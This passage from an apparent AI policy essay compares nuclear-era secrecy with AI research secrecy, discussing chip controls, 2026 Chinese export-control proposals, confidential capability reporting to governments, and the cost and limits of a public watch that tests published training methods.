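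Industrial work, rather than secrecy, accounted for most of the six years. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, mostly for plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Secrecy about the design did not last long, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies. American law still keeps weapon designs secret, but international control mainly targets the materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks fissile material and the facilities that handle it, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues.

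The history supports controlling chips more than it supports controlling ideas. As with fissile material, few factories can make advanced AI chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them. But the comparison fails in several ways that matter here:

- Physics sets the amount of fissile material that a bomb needs, and it stays at some kilograms. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall tenfold in a year.
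- Each bomb needs its own material. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on only a few.
- Physicists could work out from a few measurements roughly what a bomb would require. AI developers can predict a larger model's loss but not which dangerous abilities it will have.
- The secrecy of 1940 involved a small community with a common enemy. AI research involves tens of thousands of people in competing companies and countries.

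Early observers also had much clearer warning signs with fission than in the AI cases. By April 1939 a well-informed physicist had good reason to be alarmed, which left more than six years of usable warning out of a total lag of less than seven.

### Secrecy in 2026

AI companies also keep some research secret for their own reasons. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training compute in 2020 but gave neither for GPT-4 in 2023, and it disclosed little about how it trained o1. How much research companies now withhold is hard to measure because outsiders can't count unpublished papers. But DeepSeek described its reasoning method in detail, and Barnett points out that leading companies still publish work on training across scattered chips, which MIRI's treaty would restrict.

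Governments are starting to control what companies release. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers putting restricted models on servers abroad but not online access to them. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives examples of what companies could not export at all, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

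Because of the exemption, the draft would not affect methods that are already public, and would mainly affect the next release. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open models with the government by 22 October. Officials in Beijing can learn of a new model before its release through this kind of procedure, but nobody abroad gets similar notice.

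Secrecy slows the spread of a method, though probably not for long. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 four months after its release without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. Scher suggests that if companies kept their methods secret, others would have to rely on open research that is perhaps several months behind. Scher also notes that the important secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Fogelson and colleagues expect that secrecy could substantially slow smaller developers, but that they would still catch up eventually as long as the field shares some of its progress.

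Keeping a method secret deprives outsiders of warning about the company that found it. Suppose a company confirms in January that a method's gain grows with scale, starts a large run in July and has a dangerous model in November. If it publishes in January, outsiders have ten months to prepare, but rivals may have a similar model early the next year. If it publishes nothing, rivals might take four to six months longer, but outsiders find out in November or later. Secrecy is a reasonable trade if nobody would have prepared, but a bad one for anyone who could have used the ten months, for example to fix vulnerable software.

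Confidential reports to a government could avoid much of this loss without helping rivals. Barnett recommends that developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and suggests that governments could also station inspectors at companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. For early warning, the most useful addition would be for developers to report any new method whose gain grows with scale before they use it in a large run.

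### What a public watch could detect

A government or research institute could also monitor published methods. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific papers to look for undeclared nuclear work, and thinks this practice would adapt easily to AI. The monitors would have to test the methods as well as read about them, because programs that use citations to predict which papers will succeed late raise far too many false alarms.

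This would be fairly cheap. The four test runs described earlier, from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, would together take one H100 about 3,100 to 7,600 hours, depending on how fully they used the chip. At $2 an hour, the price implied by DeepSeek's figures, each method would cost about $6,000 to $15,000 to test. Testing a hundred methods a year would cost at most about $1.5 million in chip time, plus the salaries of people who could make the methods work.

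Such tests could have identified the transformer and mixture of experts early as methods whose gains grow with scale. They would not have revealed GPT-3's ability to learn from examples, and they would not have shown the value of training a model to reason until good enough base models existed. Detecting these would require testing the largest available models directly, and the tests would find an ability only after some model had it.

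Publishing the watch's results would help developers by giving them a list of methods that improve with scale. To avoid this, the watch could send its findings to government safety institutes first and publish them later, but the public would then get less warning.

A public watch could not test a method that a company never describes. It could look for indirect signs, such as a model that performs much better than expected from its estimated training compute, or a company that suddenly hires specialists in a neglected field. Flyorov inferred a secret programme from missing papers, but that worked because physicists had published freely until then. The leading AI companies already withhold most of what they know about training, so outsiders might not notice if one stopped publishing on a particular method.
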